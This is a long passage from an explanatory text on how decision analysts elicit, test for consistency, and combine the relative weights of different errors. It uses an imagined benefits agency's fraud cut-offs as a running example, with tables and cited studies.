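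People tend to put a higher value on lives when they choose between options than when they name a price. In 1988, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic described two road safety programmes. Under one, 500 people a year would die, at a cost of $55 million. Under the other, 570 would die, at a cost of $12 million. About two-thirds of the people asked to choose picked the safer programme, so they were willing to pay an extra $43 million to save 70 lives, or at least $614,000 per life. The researchers gave other people the same figures without the safer programme's cost and asked what cost would make the two programmes equally good. Nearly all of them named less than $55 million, which implies a value of less than $614,000 per life.

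People seem to give more weight to the most important consideration when they choose between options than when they have to name an amount that would make the options equally good. If this holds for the agency's head, her choices between pairs of systems will imply a higher weight for wrongful suspensions than the ratio she gives when asked. This gap doesn't mean that either procedure has gone wrong, and asking more questions of the same kind won't close it.

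Slovic and Lichtenstein concluded that people often have no existing value to report and instead construct one during the interview, using whatever the question makes prominent. If they are right, the interviewer helps create the weight as well as measuring it.

The opposing view is that people have fairly stable values but report them with errors, especially when the question is unclear. Carson's paper gives two examples that support this view. In a mid-20th-century survey experiment, 82% of people agreed that something "should" be done to make medical bills easier to pay, 77% agreed when the word was "could", and 63% when it was "might". Carson finds this unsurprising because the three questions mean different things. In a later poll, 22% of Americans appeared to say that the Holocaust never happened, but the question contained a confusing double negative. After the pollsters reworded it,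 the figure was 1%. The confusing wording explains the first result better than the idea that Americans construct their beliefs about the Holocaust on the spot.

Repeating a question after five minutes can't show which of the two views is right, because someone who has just made up a number will remember it. A more informative study would randomly assign managers to state a ratio or choose between systems, then bring them back a month later to use the other method. If they have stable values and make random errors, each manager's second answer should be close to her first, and the averages for the two methods should agree. If they construct their values, the second answers should shift towards whatever the second method usually produces. A mixture is also possible, in which the managers keep their order from strictest to most lenient while all the numbers move.

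There is some evidence that people construct their values when asked, and some that they already hold them. In Baron and Leshner's experiment on the amount of harm, people with protected values accepted risky policies 36% of the time if they rated the policies first, but 18% if they stated their values first. For other values, the order made no significant difference. This suggests that people construct protected values when asked, although the researchers found the effect hard to interpret. Tanner and Medin, however, found that describing outcomes as gains or losses had no effect on people with strong protected values and a robust effect on people with few. One explanation is that people who follow a rule such as "never" don't need to calculate anything, so the wording has little effect on them, whereas people who make trade-offs have to work them out each time.

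Baron and Leshner take a position between the two, and think people construct values by reflection, much as they construct concepts, and can do it well or badly. This is probably the most useful view for an interviewer. The agency's head may not have had 2.5 in mind before the interview, but she can reach it carefully, using accurate error counts and a clear description of each harm, or carelessly, by picking the middle of a scale. If two methods give her 2.5 and 4, the interviewer should show her both answers and what each would do to claimants, and let her decide which she can defend.

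### Blame, lawyers and other people's losses

The participants in these experiments were students, shoppers and other members of the public, answering for decisions they would never have to make. An operator has to face the consequences of her answer. Three pressures could affect her weights, though the evidence for each is less direct than for the reactions above.

One is blame, since the hospital experiment's results give a manager good reason to avoid the question, or to answer quickly and piously. The experiment measured what observers thought of Robert, though, not what a real director would say if he knew that they were watching. Evidence from professionals is suggestive at best. Fear of criticism may partly explain why the Italian surgeons expected to regret omitting a needed drain so much more than placing an unnecessary one, but the survey didn't separate that fear from concern for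 the patient.

Fear of blame should lead people to put more weight on whichever error is easier to see. A wrongly suspended claimant can call a newspaper, but nobody reports a fraud that went undetected, so the agency's head has a reason to overstate the harm of suspensions. In probation the incentive is reversed, because a murder by someone the system rated as low risk makes the news and needless weekly visits to an officer don't. An interviewer could ask for each weight twice, the second time on the assumption that neither error would ever become public. A large difference would suggest that the first answer includes the manager's own exposure to blame. The experiments described here don't show whether people can set publicity aside when asked.

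A written price on harm also creates legal risk. In the 1970s, Ford sent American regulators an analysis of fires in car crashes. It valued a death at about $200,000, a figure that came from the regulators themselves, and compared the total with the cost of an $11 modification to each car. Journalists later published the document in connection with fires in the Ford Pinto, and it became a standard example of a company putting profit before lives. A lawyer who remembers that case may well advise the agency's head not to write any prices down.

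That advice protects her less than it seems to. Anyone who learns the agency's cut-off can work out the weight it implies, even without a document. A document explaining why the agency chose 71% rather than 50% would at least show that somebody considered the claimants. Given how Robert's readers reacted to money, the document should compare harms to people where it truthfully can. The body responsible for the policy should adopt it, so that it isn't one manager's private estimate. Whether it would help in court depends on the country and the case.

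The remaining pressure is that most of the losses the operator weighs fall on other people. She feels the shortage of caseworkers every day but has probably never missed a rent payment because of her own software. More information about the harms may help. In the bowel scan study by Boone and colleagues, extra slides about the possible harms made some of the most extreme participants willing to trade. The participants were mostly patients, not managers, but the agency could easily do something similar. Before giving any weights, the operator could read a few typical files on each kind of error, including what the claimant did for money during the four weeks without benefit. The files have to be typical because a single case of eviction could push her weight as far in the other direction.

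## How can the answers be tested for consistency?

If a manager partly makes up her weights during the interview, somebody should check them before they go into the software. An interviewer can check whether her answers contradict each other, whether she gives the same answers when the questions are asked in another form or on another day, and whether she accepts the decisions that follow from them.

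It helps to agree beforehand how much the answers may disagree, and to measure the disagreement by the number of claims that would be decided differently. Suppose there is no review option. Raising the weight of a wrongful suspension from 2.5 frauds to 4 then raises the invented agency's cut-off from 71% to 80%, which changes about 130 of its 120,000 decisions a year. Raising the weight from 1 to 2.5, an increase of the same size, changes more than 2,000. Suppose the manager and the interviewer settle on a limit of 150 changed decisions a year.

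### Order

The simplest test is to ask which harm in each pair is worse, without using numbers. If the manager says that a suspension is worse than a fraud, a fraud is worse than a review, and a review is worse than a suspension, her answers form a circle and are inconsistent. The usual remedy is to reread the descriptions of the harms, in case she pictured different cases each time, and then repeat the questions.

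Passing this test doesn't prove much when the list of harms is short. With three harms, someone who tossed a coin for each pair would avoid a circle three times out of four. With five harms and ten pairs, they would avoid one only 12% of the time. The interviewer can also compare the ranking with the numbers that the manager gives later. *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, in which 200 people weighed up sites for nuclear waste, measured internal consistency in this way.

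### Multiplication

If the answers are consistent, multiplying two linked ratios should give the third. Suppose the manager says that a wrongful suspension is as bad as 2.5 frauds and that a fraud is as bad as 4 reviews, where a review includes both the claimant's delay and the caseworker's time. A suspension should then be as bad as 2.5 × 4 = 10 reviews. If she says 5 when the interviewer asks her to compare suspensions and reviews directly, her answers are inconsistent.

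When people compare two harms directly, they often give a larger ratio than their other answers imply. Baron, Wu and colleagues (2001), in *Analog scale, magnitude estimation, and person trade-off as measures of health utility*, asked 20 people, mostly students, how bad some disabilities were compared with others. On average, they judged blindness in one eye to be 0.138 times as bad as total blindness, and total blindness to be 0.174 times as bad as being both blind and deaf. Multiplying these gives 0.024, but when asked directly, they judged blindness in one eye to be 0.106 times as bad as being blind and deaf, more than four times that figure. People probably don't distinguish enough between the conditions. For example, someone who answers "half" to all three questions gives half for the direct comparison, when the other two answers imply a quarter.

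The person trade-off has the same problem. In *The person trade-off method and the transitivity principle*, Dolan and Tsuchiya found that very few answers about patients of different ages passed the multiplication test. Ideas about fairness in choosing whom to help don't seem to explain this, because Baron and colleagues found just as much inconsistency when they asked only how bad each condition was.

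### Saaty's consistency ratio

The standard measure of such contradictions comes from Thomas Saaty's analytic hierarchy process. As before, the weights are the geometric means of the rows, here scaled so that a review has a weight of 1.

| | Suspension | Fraud | Review | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.32 | 6.30 |
| Fraud | 0.4 | 1 | 4 | 1.17 | 3.17 |
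| Review | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.37 | 1 |

To check how well these weights reproduce her answers, we multiply each entry in the suspension row by the weight of the harm in its column and add the results: 1 × 6.30 + 2.5 × 3.17 + 5 × 1 = 19.24. Dividing by the weight of a suspension, 6.30, gives 3.054, and the other two rows give the same figure. Perfectly consistent answers would give exactly 3, the number of harms. The consistency index is the excess over 3, divided by one less than the number of harms, so it is 0.054/2, or 0.027.

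Saaty then divided this index by its average for tables filled in at random to get the consistency ratio. For three harms, that average is 0.58, according to *Research on the Evaluation Index System of Enterprise Production Efficiency* (2024), which reproduces the standard list of averages. The manager's ratio is 0.027/0.58, or about 0.05. This is below the conventional limit of 0.10, so the answers count as consistent enough.

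But her answers don't settle what the software should do. With weights of 10, 4 and 1, the agency pays claims with a fraud probability below 25%, suspends those above 90% and reviews the rest. With the geometric-mean weights, it pays those below 1/3.17, or 31%, and suspends those above 1 − 1/6.30, or 84%. The agency's yearly figures put 5,700 claims between 25% and 50%, mostly towards the lower end, so raising the lower threshold would by itself let roughly 1,500 claims a year through without a caseworker seeing them, ten times the limit of 150. The software would also suspend all claimants with an 87% probability of fraud instead of sending them for review, although 13 in every 100 of them are honest.

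Saaty's limit allows even larger gaps. If the manager keeps her first two answers, the ratio stays below 0.10 for any direct answer from 4 to 27 reviews. The agency would review claims between 34% and 82% if her answer were 4, and between 18% and 95% if it were 27.

The limit is lenient because it compares the manager's answers with random ones. *Recent advances on inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons* (2015) explains that 0.10 means the answers are a tenth as inconsistent as random ones, and most managers can do a good deal better than random. Other measures can give the opposite result. One by Waldemar Koczkodaj uses the proportional gap between the direct answer and the implied one. Here 5 is half of 10, so the gap is 0.5, which is above Koczkodaj's limit of one third, and the manager fails the test.

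Neither measure shows which answer is wrong. Changing any one of the three answers would remove the contradiction, and each change would give the agency a different policy.

| What she changes | Suspension, in reviews | Fraud, in reviews | Claims to review | Cut-off with no review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A suspension equals 10 reviews, not 5 | 10 | 4 | 25% to 90% | 71% |
| A suspension equals 1.25 frauds, not 2.5 | 5 | 4 | 25% to 80% | 56% |
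| A fraud equals 2 reviews, not 4 | 5 | 2 | 50% to 80% | 71% |
| Nothing (geometric means) | 6.3 | 3.2 | 31% to 84% | 66% |

The geometric means spread the error over all three answers, so the resulting weights match none of them. The interviewer should show her the first three rows and ask which she would defend. With ten harms and 45 pairs, nobody can spot contradictions by eye, so the consistency ratio is still useful, but only for deciding where to look for them.

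### Asking in a different way

Procedural invariance is the requirement that different ways of asking yield the same weight. To test it, the interviewer elicits the weight by two methods that have little in common, such as the direct ratio and a series of choices between systems. The interviewer then converts each weight into a cut-off and counts the claims that fall between the two cut-offs. Weights of 2.5 and 4 would pass, with about 130 claims between their cut-offs, but weights of 1 and 2.5 would fail.

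The interviewer should use the two methods on different days, or at least with other work in between. Baron and colleagues gave their subjects person trade-off questions twice, once alone and once with each question straight after the matching ratio question. In the second round, nine of the 20 gave trade-off answers that were identical to their ratio answers but differed from their first-round answers, evidently because they had copied the ratio across. If an interviewer asks both questions in a row, matching answers are therefore not good evidence of consistency.

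People's answers are often inconsistent when researchers apply the methods separately. The doctors in South Asia who rated the harms of tuberculosis treatment had a median ratio of 3 by one method and 33 by the other. Even very similar methods can produce different answers. Abellan (2024) compared two procedures for valuing health that both used only rankings, and found that between 1.5% and 33% of people reversed their preference, depending on the question. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, who had the same people use five weighting methods, note that earlier studies had also obtained different weights from different methods.

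When the weights differ too much, averaging them hides the problem. It is better to ask the manager what she was thinking about each time. She may have been thinking about public money in one session and a claimant's rent in the other. If so, she should decide what the weight covers.

### Asking again after two weeks

A retest repeats the questions after a delay, in a different order and without the earlier answers in view. The calculation and the limit are the same as for comparing two methods. If the weight has changed by more than the limit, the interviewer asks the manager what has changed since the first test. A new budget or a press story might explain the difference, and the manager can decide whether that reason should count. If nothing has changed, she hasn't settled on a weight yet.

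Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, ran the test ten times over two weeks. Participants chose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and they saw six of the pairs repeatedly. In the larger of two studies, which analyzed answers from 52 people, hardly anyone changed their answers on the three easy pairs. On the three controversial pairs, 12% to 14% of answers differed from the person's usual choice. Only five of the 52 people never changed an answer.

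People took longer over the answers that broke their pattern, so haste doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency. They wavered most when their apparent priorities made two patients nearly equal. This is fairly reassuring for an agency, because a manager who wavers between two nearly equal settings loses little by choosing either one.

Boerstler and colleagues also asked participants to confirm each choice and gave them a button to go back. Participants used the button in fewer than 2% of trials, far less often than they changed their minds between sessions, so a confirmation prompt cannot replace a retest.

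Numeric weights are less stable than choices. In *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach* (Moolla, Schneider and Marten, 2025), 220 Germans assigned swing weights to nine kinds of health problem, such as pain and loneliness, and did so again two weeks later. Only 42% put the same problem at the top both times, compared with the 11% expected from guessing.

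They measured the agreement between weights by the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if everybody repeats their answers exactly and near 0 if a person's second answer is no closer to their first than to a stranger's. For five of the nine problems it was below 0.40, which they class as poor, and for the other four it was moderate. (Their abstract says 70% of these values were poor, which doesn't match the results.) The table adds figures that Moolla and colleagues quote for other methods. It also includes a standard gamble figure from *Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of Valuing the Arabic Version of SF-6D*, in which 21 people in Lebanon repeated an interview after three to four weeks.

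| Method | Agreement between sessions | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | 0.78 to 0.94 | Intraclass correlation |
| Time trade-off | 0.84 | Intraclass correlation |
| Standard gamble | 0.67 | Intraclass correlation |
| Swing weights | Below 0.40 for five problems, 0.41 to 0.59 for four | Intraclass correlation |
| Choice between two options | 0.49 to 0.78 | Kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) |

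These figures come from different populations and aren't strictly comparable. The standard gamble result also pools mild and severe conditions. Nearly everyone rates the severe ones as worse, which raises the correlation even if individual answers change over time. Six of the 21 people in that study swapped the order of the two worst conditions.

Some of the instability among the Germans came from inattention, since 24 of them reported a different level of education the second time. A manager in a face-to-face interview should be more attentive. The study's most encouraging result is that the group's average values hardly changed, but an agency that asks only one manager can't expect the same stability, because it came from individual errors cancelling out across 220 people.

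### Changing the range

With swing weighting, the manager's weights should change when the amounts change. She gave 100 points to cutting wrongful suspensions from 100 a month to 20, and 50 points to cutting undetected frauds from 280 to 180. The interviewer now offers to cut suspensions from 60 to 20, which is half the original reduction, and keeps the cut in frauds the same. If each suspension counts the same, the smaller cut in suspensions is worth 50 points on her original scale, so she should find the two improvements equally valuable.

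If she still says that the suspensions matter twice as much, her weight rises from 2.5 frauds to 5. That raises the cut-off from 71% to 83% and changes about 200 decisions a year, which is over the limit. The interviewer should read the new ratio back to her and, if she rejects it, rely on questions about single cases.

A related check is whether the parts of a range add up to the whole. If going from 100 suspensions to 20 is worth 100 points, then going from 100 to 60 and from 60 to 20 should together be worth 100. Baron and Ubel (2002) found in *Types of inconsistency in health-state utility judgments* that the parts tend to add up to more than the whole. In the study by Baron and colleagues, 19 of 20 people said that going deaf was a worse change for a blind person than going blind was for a healthy one. That answer implies that blindness is less than half as bad as being both blind and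 deaf. When they then rated blindness on a scale, 19 of the 20 put it at half as bad or more, although they had been instructed to keep the two answers consistent.

At the agency, a mismatch might have a good reason. The manager may think the last 20 suspensions are worse than the first because they always affect the same families. In that case, she needs a separate weight for repeat suspensions.

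### Predicting fresh choices

A weight should predict choices that weren't used to derive it. To test this, the interviewer shows the manager pairs of systems she hasn't seen and counts how often she picks the one that does less harm according to that weight.

The test should use pairs on which two plausible weights, such as 2.5 and 5, disagree, because quite different weights agree on most random pairs. This is why the 91% in the ten-subject study of cancer tests was hard to judge. For example, a 75% cut-off causes 225 wrongful suspensions and misses 3,400 frauds, while an 87.5% cut-off causes 180 and misses 3,600. A manager with a weight of 2.5 should choose the lower cut-off, and one with a weight of 5 should choose the higher. If a manager states a weight of 2.5 but her choices over ten such pairs fit 5 better, her stated weight has failed the test, and the interviewer can use her choices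 to search for a better one.

Nobody should expect the weights to predict every held-out choice. Moolla and colleagues cite a British study in which values from the same swing-weighting survey predicted 78% of held-out choices between health states. How often people give the same answer twice limits this accuracy, so repeating a few pairs helps to estimate the limit. If the manager changes her mind on one hard pair in eight, a weight that predicts seven out of eight is about as accurate as it can be.

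### Showing her the decisions

In the last test, the interviewer shows the manager what her weights would do by presenting past claims from just above and just below each cut-off, along with the monthly totals. The interviewer asks whether she would sign off on them, then counts how many decisions she would reverse in each direction.

If she reverses decisions in only one direction, the weight is probably wrong. For example, if she wants a caseworker to look at most of the claims the software would suspend, she thinks a suspension is worse than she said. If she reverses some decisions each way, the weight may be fine, and she may be reacting to facts the model lacks, such as a letter from a landlord. She may also distrust the probabilities, which is a matter for the technical staff.

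This test can settle the contradiction between the answers of 5 and 10 reviews. The interviewer describes 100 claims that each have an 87% chance of being fraudulent. The agency can review all 100, or suspend all 100 and wrongly cut off 13 people. She can choose between these options without thinking about ratios. If a wrongful suspension is as bad as 10 reviews, suspending all the claims does as much harm as 130 reviews, so she should prefer the 100 reviews. If it is as bad as 5, suspending them does only as much harm as 65 reviews, so she should prefer to suspend.

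She may adjust the weight until she likes the totals, for reasons unrelated to the harms. The real reason may be a shortage of staff, as in Philadelphia. If the weight changes at this stage, the interviewer should repeat the earlier tests on the new one.

### Consistent and wrong

A manager can pass the multiplication test with the wrong weights. Suppose her real ratios are 2.5, 4 and 10, but she exaggerates by squaring them and says 6.25, 16 and 100. Since 6.25 × 16 = 100, Saaty's ratio is zero. The agency would then pay only the claims below about 6% and suspend only those above 99%, leaving caseworkers with more reviews than they could handle. If she exaggerates in the same way every time, she will also pass a retest. Checking whether parts add up to wholes can catch this distortion, because squaring preserves products but not sums.

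A consistency test can't catch something that the person answering leaves out every time. If nobody has told her that some suspended claimants lose their homes, all her answers will omit that harm, and they may still agree with each other. Baron and colleagues make the general point that inconsistent answers can't all be valid, but consistent answers may also be invalid.

Answers can even be stable because people thought less about them. In the German study, the patients' weights were less stable than the general public's. Agreement was poor on eight of the nine health problems for patients, compared with three for the public. Age explains part of the difference. Moolla and colleagues also suggest that healthy people use simple rules, which are easy to repeat, while patients draw on a more complicated experience of illness. An agency that chose interviewees for their consistency might therefore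 select the people who know least about the harm.

### Should contradictions be repaired?

An interviewer can remove contradictions without making the answers any better. The easiest way is to ask only two of the three questions, because answers of 2.5 and 4 can't contradict each other without a third. Software can also remove contradictions. Bozóki (2013), in *On reducing inconsistency of pairwise comparison matrices below an acceptance threshold*, describes how to find the smallest number of answers that need changing to get under a limit such as Saaty's. Bozóki means this to help the decision-maker review her answers while she is still there. If an analyst uses it to change her answers after she has left, the agency will get consistent weights based partly on answers she never gave.

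Pressure has a similar effect. A manager who hears that her answers "don't add up" may change whichever number ends the conversation soonest.

Decision analysts reply that first answers have no special authority, and that people form a considered judgement by confronting their contradictions. The statistician Leonard Savage noticed that his choices between some gambles broke a rule of his own theory, so he changed one and wrote that he had "corrected an error". By this reasoning, the manager who says 2.5, 4 and 5 hasn't yet worked out what she thinks, and the interviewer helps her by pointing out the inconsistency. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, surveyed people about risk, confronted them with their inconsistent choices, let them reconsider, and treated the revised choices as the better measure.

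*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) tested whether people see their own contradictions as errors. Participants first said which rules they wanted their choices to follow, then chose between gambles for real money, and then saw where they had broken the rules. They could change the choice, drop the rule, do both or leave things as they were. The order test relies on the rule that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer A to C. Of the 41 violations of this rule, participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 66%, dropped the rule in 5% and left the contradiction alone in 17%.

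As a check, the researchers had included absurd rules, such as preferring C to A in that situation. Few people chose these rules, but those who did and then broke them changed their choices to comply in 20% of cases. So some people will change their answers to fit almost any rule an experimenter shows them. But none of the changes involved the absurd version of the order rule, which suggests that people revise their order for a better reason than obedience.

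In *Reconsidering mistakes* (2026), Bayle, Dubois and Varaine reanalysed the data rule by rule. People revised their choices to fit a sensible rule more often than to fit an absurd one, but only for two of the six rules. One was the order rule. The other was that if you choose A from among A, B and C, you should also choose A when C is unavailable, and the effect for this rule held up in a new experiment with 451 people. The rule most like Savage's showed no such effect. That agrees with a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people the arguments for Savage's rule and many still broke it. The other possible reading of such results, described in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), is that some people consider their violations rational and mean to keep them.

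These experiments give an interviewer good grounds for treating a circle in the manager's ranking as a mistake. However, none of them tested the multiplication rule, and they dealt with choices about risk, not with how bad a harm to somebody else is. The closest evidence comes from Baron and colleagues, who found that training people to be consistent reduced contradictions, carried over from one method to another, and brought the results of two methods closer together. This suggests that people did more than tidy up the numbers in front of them, though they may also have learned what sort of answer the researchers wanted.

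Some contradictions are deliberate. In Baron and Ubel's study, people who agreed that blindness is a serious harm also said that preventing a blind person's death does as much good as preventing a healthy person's. These answers can't both be true on a single scale of health. A follow-up experiment indicated that people meant both answers, and many would call valuing the two lives equally a matter of equal respect. A manager might likewise insist that every wrongful suspension counts the same, while agreeing that a suspension does more damage to a claimant without savings. If the interviewer "corrects" her answers, the weights will no longer include a principle she holds.

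Baron and Ubel recommend giving people the chance to reflect on such conflicts. The interviewer can show the manager her three answers, explain the arithmetic and how each possible change would affect claimants, and avoid hinting at which to choose. She should be free to change nothing. The agency should keep her original answers beside any revised ones, and the interviewer can ask a fresh set of questions two weeks later to check whether the revision lasted. If she still stands by 2.5, 4 and 5, the agency should record all three, and nobody should average them for her.

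## What if people disagree, or cannot give one number?

The head of the benefits agency may choose a weight of 2.5 while her deputy says 1 and a claimants' group says 10. Without a review option, those weights put the cut-off for suspension at 71%, 50% and 91% respectively. All three may have thought carefully and passed every consistency test, but the software can use only one cut-off.

### How far apart people are

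In an experiment on risk assessment in criminal justice, researchers asked 575 Americans to choose a cost ratio between false alarms and misses, randomly varying the seriousness of the offence and the stage of the criminal process the assessment served. Participants preferred ratios with more false alarms than misses, but accepted fewer false alarms than existing risk tools produce. Their answers depended on the seriousness of the offence and on their skill with numbers, so a person's ratio partly reflects how easily they handle ratios.

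The ratios that agencies publish are often error counts, as in Philadelphia and Durham, so they don't show that the tools' owners care more about misses than the public does. A participant who chooses three false alarms per miss may also be describing a result they would tolerate rather than giving a harm weight.

Research on criminal law has mixed results. *Justice before expediency* describes three experiments with 2,492 people about proxy crimes, which are acts, such as carrying burglary tools, that the law bans because they tend to accompany another offence. People's attitudes to such laws depended mainly on how many innocent people the laws would convict, and much less on how many guilty people would go free. But according to *Error Aversions and Due Process*, many people consider controlling crime at least as important as avoiding wrongful convictions. Surveys probably differ partly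 because false alarms have different consequences, since extra supervision is much milder than a conviction. This can't explain all the variation, because people also disagree about convictions.

In *What Should AI See?*, Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022) asked the public about mistakes by self-driving cars. A car's vision software gives each part of a camera image a probability of being street, person, vehicle and so on. It normally picks the most probable label, which treats every mistake as equally bad. In their example, part of an image has a 60% probability of being street and a 40% probability of being a dog. If mistaking a dog for street is twice as bad as the reverse, the expected harm is 0.8 for the label "street" and 0.6 for "dog", so the software should choose "dog".

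Between June 2019 and November 2020, visitors to Chan and colleagues' online survey entered 5,045 proposals for how bad particular confusions would be. The answers differed significantly between men and women, and between people taking the perspective of a passenger and people taking that of someone outside the car. These differences were large enough to affect how reliably the software detected pedestrians at a safety-critical distance. Chan and colleagues neither recommend nor reject using the answers in real cars. People who choose to fill in an online survey may not resemble the public. Most people are passengers on some days and pedestrians on others, so a carmaker that asked them only as passengers could end up with software that detects pedestrians more or less reliably than if it had also asked them as pedestrians.

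### Whose weights should count?

The agency's head has the best view of the whole system. She sees both kinds of error, knows how long it takes to pay arrears, and has to answer for the results. But she answers to a minister, not to claimants, and her number may be influenced by her fear of bad press or a shortage of caseworkers.

Someone who has gone four weeks without housing benefit knows more than the person running the system about what a wrongful suspension involves. Claimants can therefore describe how bad the harm is, but they may not weigh it fairly against fraud. An honest claimant loses almost nothing if the agency never suspends anyone, so she has little reason to give fraud any weight. Taxpayers have the opposite incentive, which is to give little weight to wrongful suspensions.

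The public pays for the system, and anyone might one day need housing benefit. Palo Alto University's *Bail reform* summarises a 2020 article by the psychologist Nicholas Scurich and a colleague, who argue that taking public opinion into account may make risk algorithms in California's courts more legitimate. That is a good reason to ask the public, but people can accept a weight as legitimate even if it is a poor estimate of the harm. Most voters have never had their rent money stopped, and a majority can easily undervalue a loss that falls on a small minority.

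Governments also have official values, such as the value of a statistical life. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay €50 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay €5 million to prevent one death on average, so that is the value of a statistical life. If a missed diagnosis kills one patient in 500, its expected cost is €10,000. If a needless scan costs €1,000 and neither error does any other harm, *k* is 10. Using the same value everywhere keeps a hospital from valuing a death differently than the road authority does, and anyone can look up the figure and dispute it.

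No official value exists for most of the harms an operator has to weigh, including a wrongful suspension. Where values exist, they depend on the method economists used. Wheeler (2026), in *Notes on Valuing the Cost of Crime*, contrasts what people say they would pay to reduce crime with what local merchants spend on it. Wheeler also criticises an evaluation of READI, a programme against gun violence in Chicago, which put the benefit at about $180,000 per participant, or three times the cost. That figure combines survey-based values with projections of how much crime each participant would commit over a lifetime. If the true benefit is less than a third of that estimate, the programme costs more than it is worth.

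These groups don't all have to answer the same question. Claimants and fraud investigators can describe what each error does, and the operator can supply error counts and staffing limits. The body with political authority over the agency can then set the trade-off between claimants and taxpayers, using official values where they fit. The operator should still give her own weight, because a large gap between her number and the official one is worth explaining before the system goes live.

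### Combining the answers

Suppose one person thinks a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and another thinks a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss. Their values of *k* are 10 and 0.1. The ordinary average is 5.05, which would make a miss about five times as bad as a false alarm. But if the interviewer had asked how many misses are as bad as one false alarm, the answers would have been 0.1 and 10, and the same average of 5.05 would make the false alarm the worse error.

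The geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* answers, avoids this problem. Here it is the square root of 10 × 0.1, which is 1, whichever way round the interviewer asks the question. A result of 1 means the harms are equally bad, which makes sense because the two people disagree equally strongly in opposite directions.

The choice of average also matters in less extreme cases, such as the agency's three weights of 1, 2.5 and 10 frauds for a wrongful suspension.

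| Method | Suspension, in frauds | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average of the weights | 4.5 | 82% |
| Ordinary average of the inverse weights, turned back | 2 | 67% |
| Geometric mean | 2.92 | 75% |
| Median | 2.5 | 71% |

The first two rows use the same answers and the same kind of average, but the cut-offs differ by 15 percentage points because of the wording of the question.

Averaging the cut-offs themselves also gives the same result in both directions, as does taking the median, at least with an odd number of people. The geometric mean has an advantage when there are three or more harms. Suppose three people say that a suspension is as bad as 2, 3 and 10 frauds, and that a fraud is as bad as 10, 3 and 2 delays. Each person is consistent, so their ratios of suspension to delay are 20, 9 and 20. The medians are 3, 3 and 20, which are inconsistent because 3 × 3 is 9, not 20. The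 geometric means are 3.9, 3.9 and 15.3, which are consistent apart from rounding.

The median is harder to manipulate than the geometric mean. If five committee members give weights of 1, 1.5, 2.5, 4 and 10, the geometric mean is 2.7 and the median is 2.5. If the last member says 1,000 instead of 10, the geometric mean rises to 6.8 and the cut-off from 73% to 87%, but the median doesn't change. The median also stays finite if one member has a protected value, whose infinite weight would make the geometric mean infinite.

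### What an average hides

An average weight depends on who is asked and how their answers are combined. If 90 taxpayers give a weight of 1 and 10 claimants give a weight of 10, the geometric mean of all 100 answers is 1.26, which gives a cut-off of 56%. If the agency first averages within each group and then counts the two groups equally, the mean is 3.16 and the cut-off is 76%. The agency can't use a formula to decide whether claimants should count as a tenth of the people or as half of the parties, so it should report each group's answers separately.

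A single figure can also hide a disagreement about facts. The deputy may have said 1 because he believes suspended claimants can get an emergency loan. If they can't, averaging his answer with the others builds his mistake into the weight. Discussion is better than averaging here. Each member can privately write down a weight and their reasons, see everyone's answers without names, discuss them, and then answer again. Writing first makes it harder for the most senior person to set everyone else's number, and comparing the two rounds shows who changed their mind and why.

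Sometimes people agree about the facts and still disagree about the weight. A vote may then reflect their views more honestly than an average, particularly if there is no sensible midpoint, as with whether the software should ever suspend anyone before a caseworker has looked at the claim. For a single cut-off, a vote and the median weight give the same result. In the committee of five, the members with weights of 1, 1.5 and 2.5 would all vote against raising the cut-off above 71%, and the members with weights of 2.5, 4 and 10 would all vote against lowering it. With more than two kinds of harm, there may be no option that would win a vote against each of the others, and the result can depend on the order of the votes.

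Neither procedure protects a minority whose losses the majority doesn't care about. If the agency fears that, it should set a separate limit on wrongful suspensions rather than rely on a vote to produce the right weight.

### How much harm does a wrong weight do?

Before the committee spends more time on its disagreement, somebody should check how much difference it makes. The table uses the agency's yearly error counts to compare three cut-offs under three possible weights. The totals measure harm in undetected frauds, and the percentages show the extra harm compared with the best cut-off in the row.

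| True weight of a wrongful suspension | Cut-off 50% (set for a weight of 1) | Cut-off 71.4% (set for 2.5) | Cut-off 87.5% (set for 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,360 | 3,600 (+7%) | 3,780 (+12.5%) |
| 2.5 | 5,160 (+30%) | 3,960 | 4,050 (+2%) |
| 7 | 10,560 (+117%) | 5,040 (+4%) | 4,860 |

The choice between a weight of 2.5 and a weight of 7 hardly matters, because the cut-off based on either one comes within 4% of the best result under both. But using a weight of 1 when the correct weight is 7 more than doubles the harm. At this agency, overestimating the harm of a suspension is therefore much safer than underestimating it.

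A wrong weight affects only the claims whose probability of fraud lies between the wrong cut-off and the right one. If the true weight is *w*, the expected harm added on each of these claims is (1 + *w*) times the distance between its probability and the right cut-off. For example, with a true weight of 2.5, suspending a claim at 60% adds 3.5 × 0.114, or 0.4 frauds. A small error therefore affects few claims and does little harm on each, while a large error affects more claims, including some far from the right cut-off.

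*Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices* (*BMC Medical Informatics and Decision Making*, 2025) contains a more general calculation. It uses a "risk ratio", which is *k* multiplied by the number of people with the disease and divided by the number without it. If 1% of people have the disease, a risk ratio of 1 means a *k* of 99. The researchers wrote formulas for the error rates of four imaginary tests, from fairly accurate to poor. They set each test's cut-off for a risk ratio of 1 and calculated how much extra harm that cut-off would do if the true ratio were higher.

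| True risk ratio | Extra harm, most accurate test | Extra harm, least accurate test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 11% |
| 4 | 30% | 51% |
| 8 | 77% | 145% |
| 10 | 98% | 196% |
| 16 | 158% | 355% |

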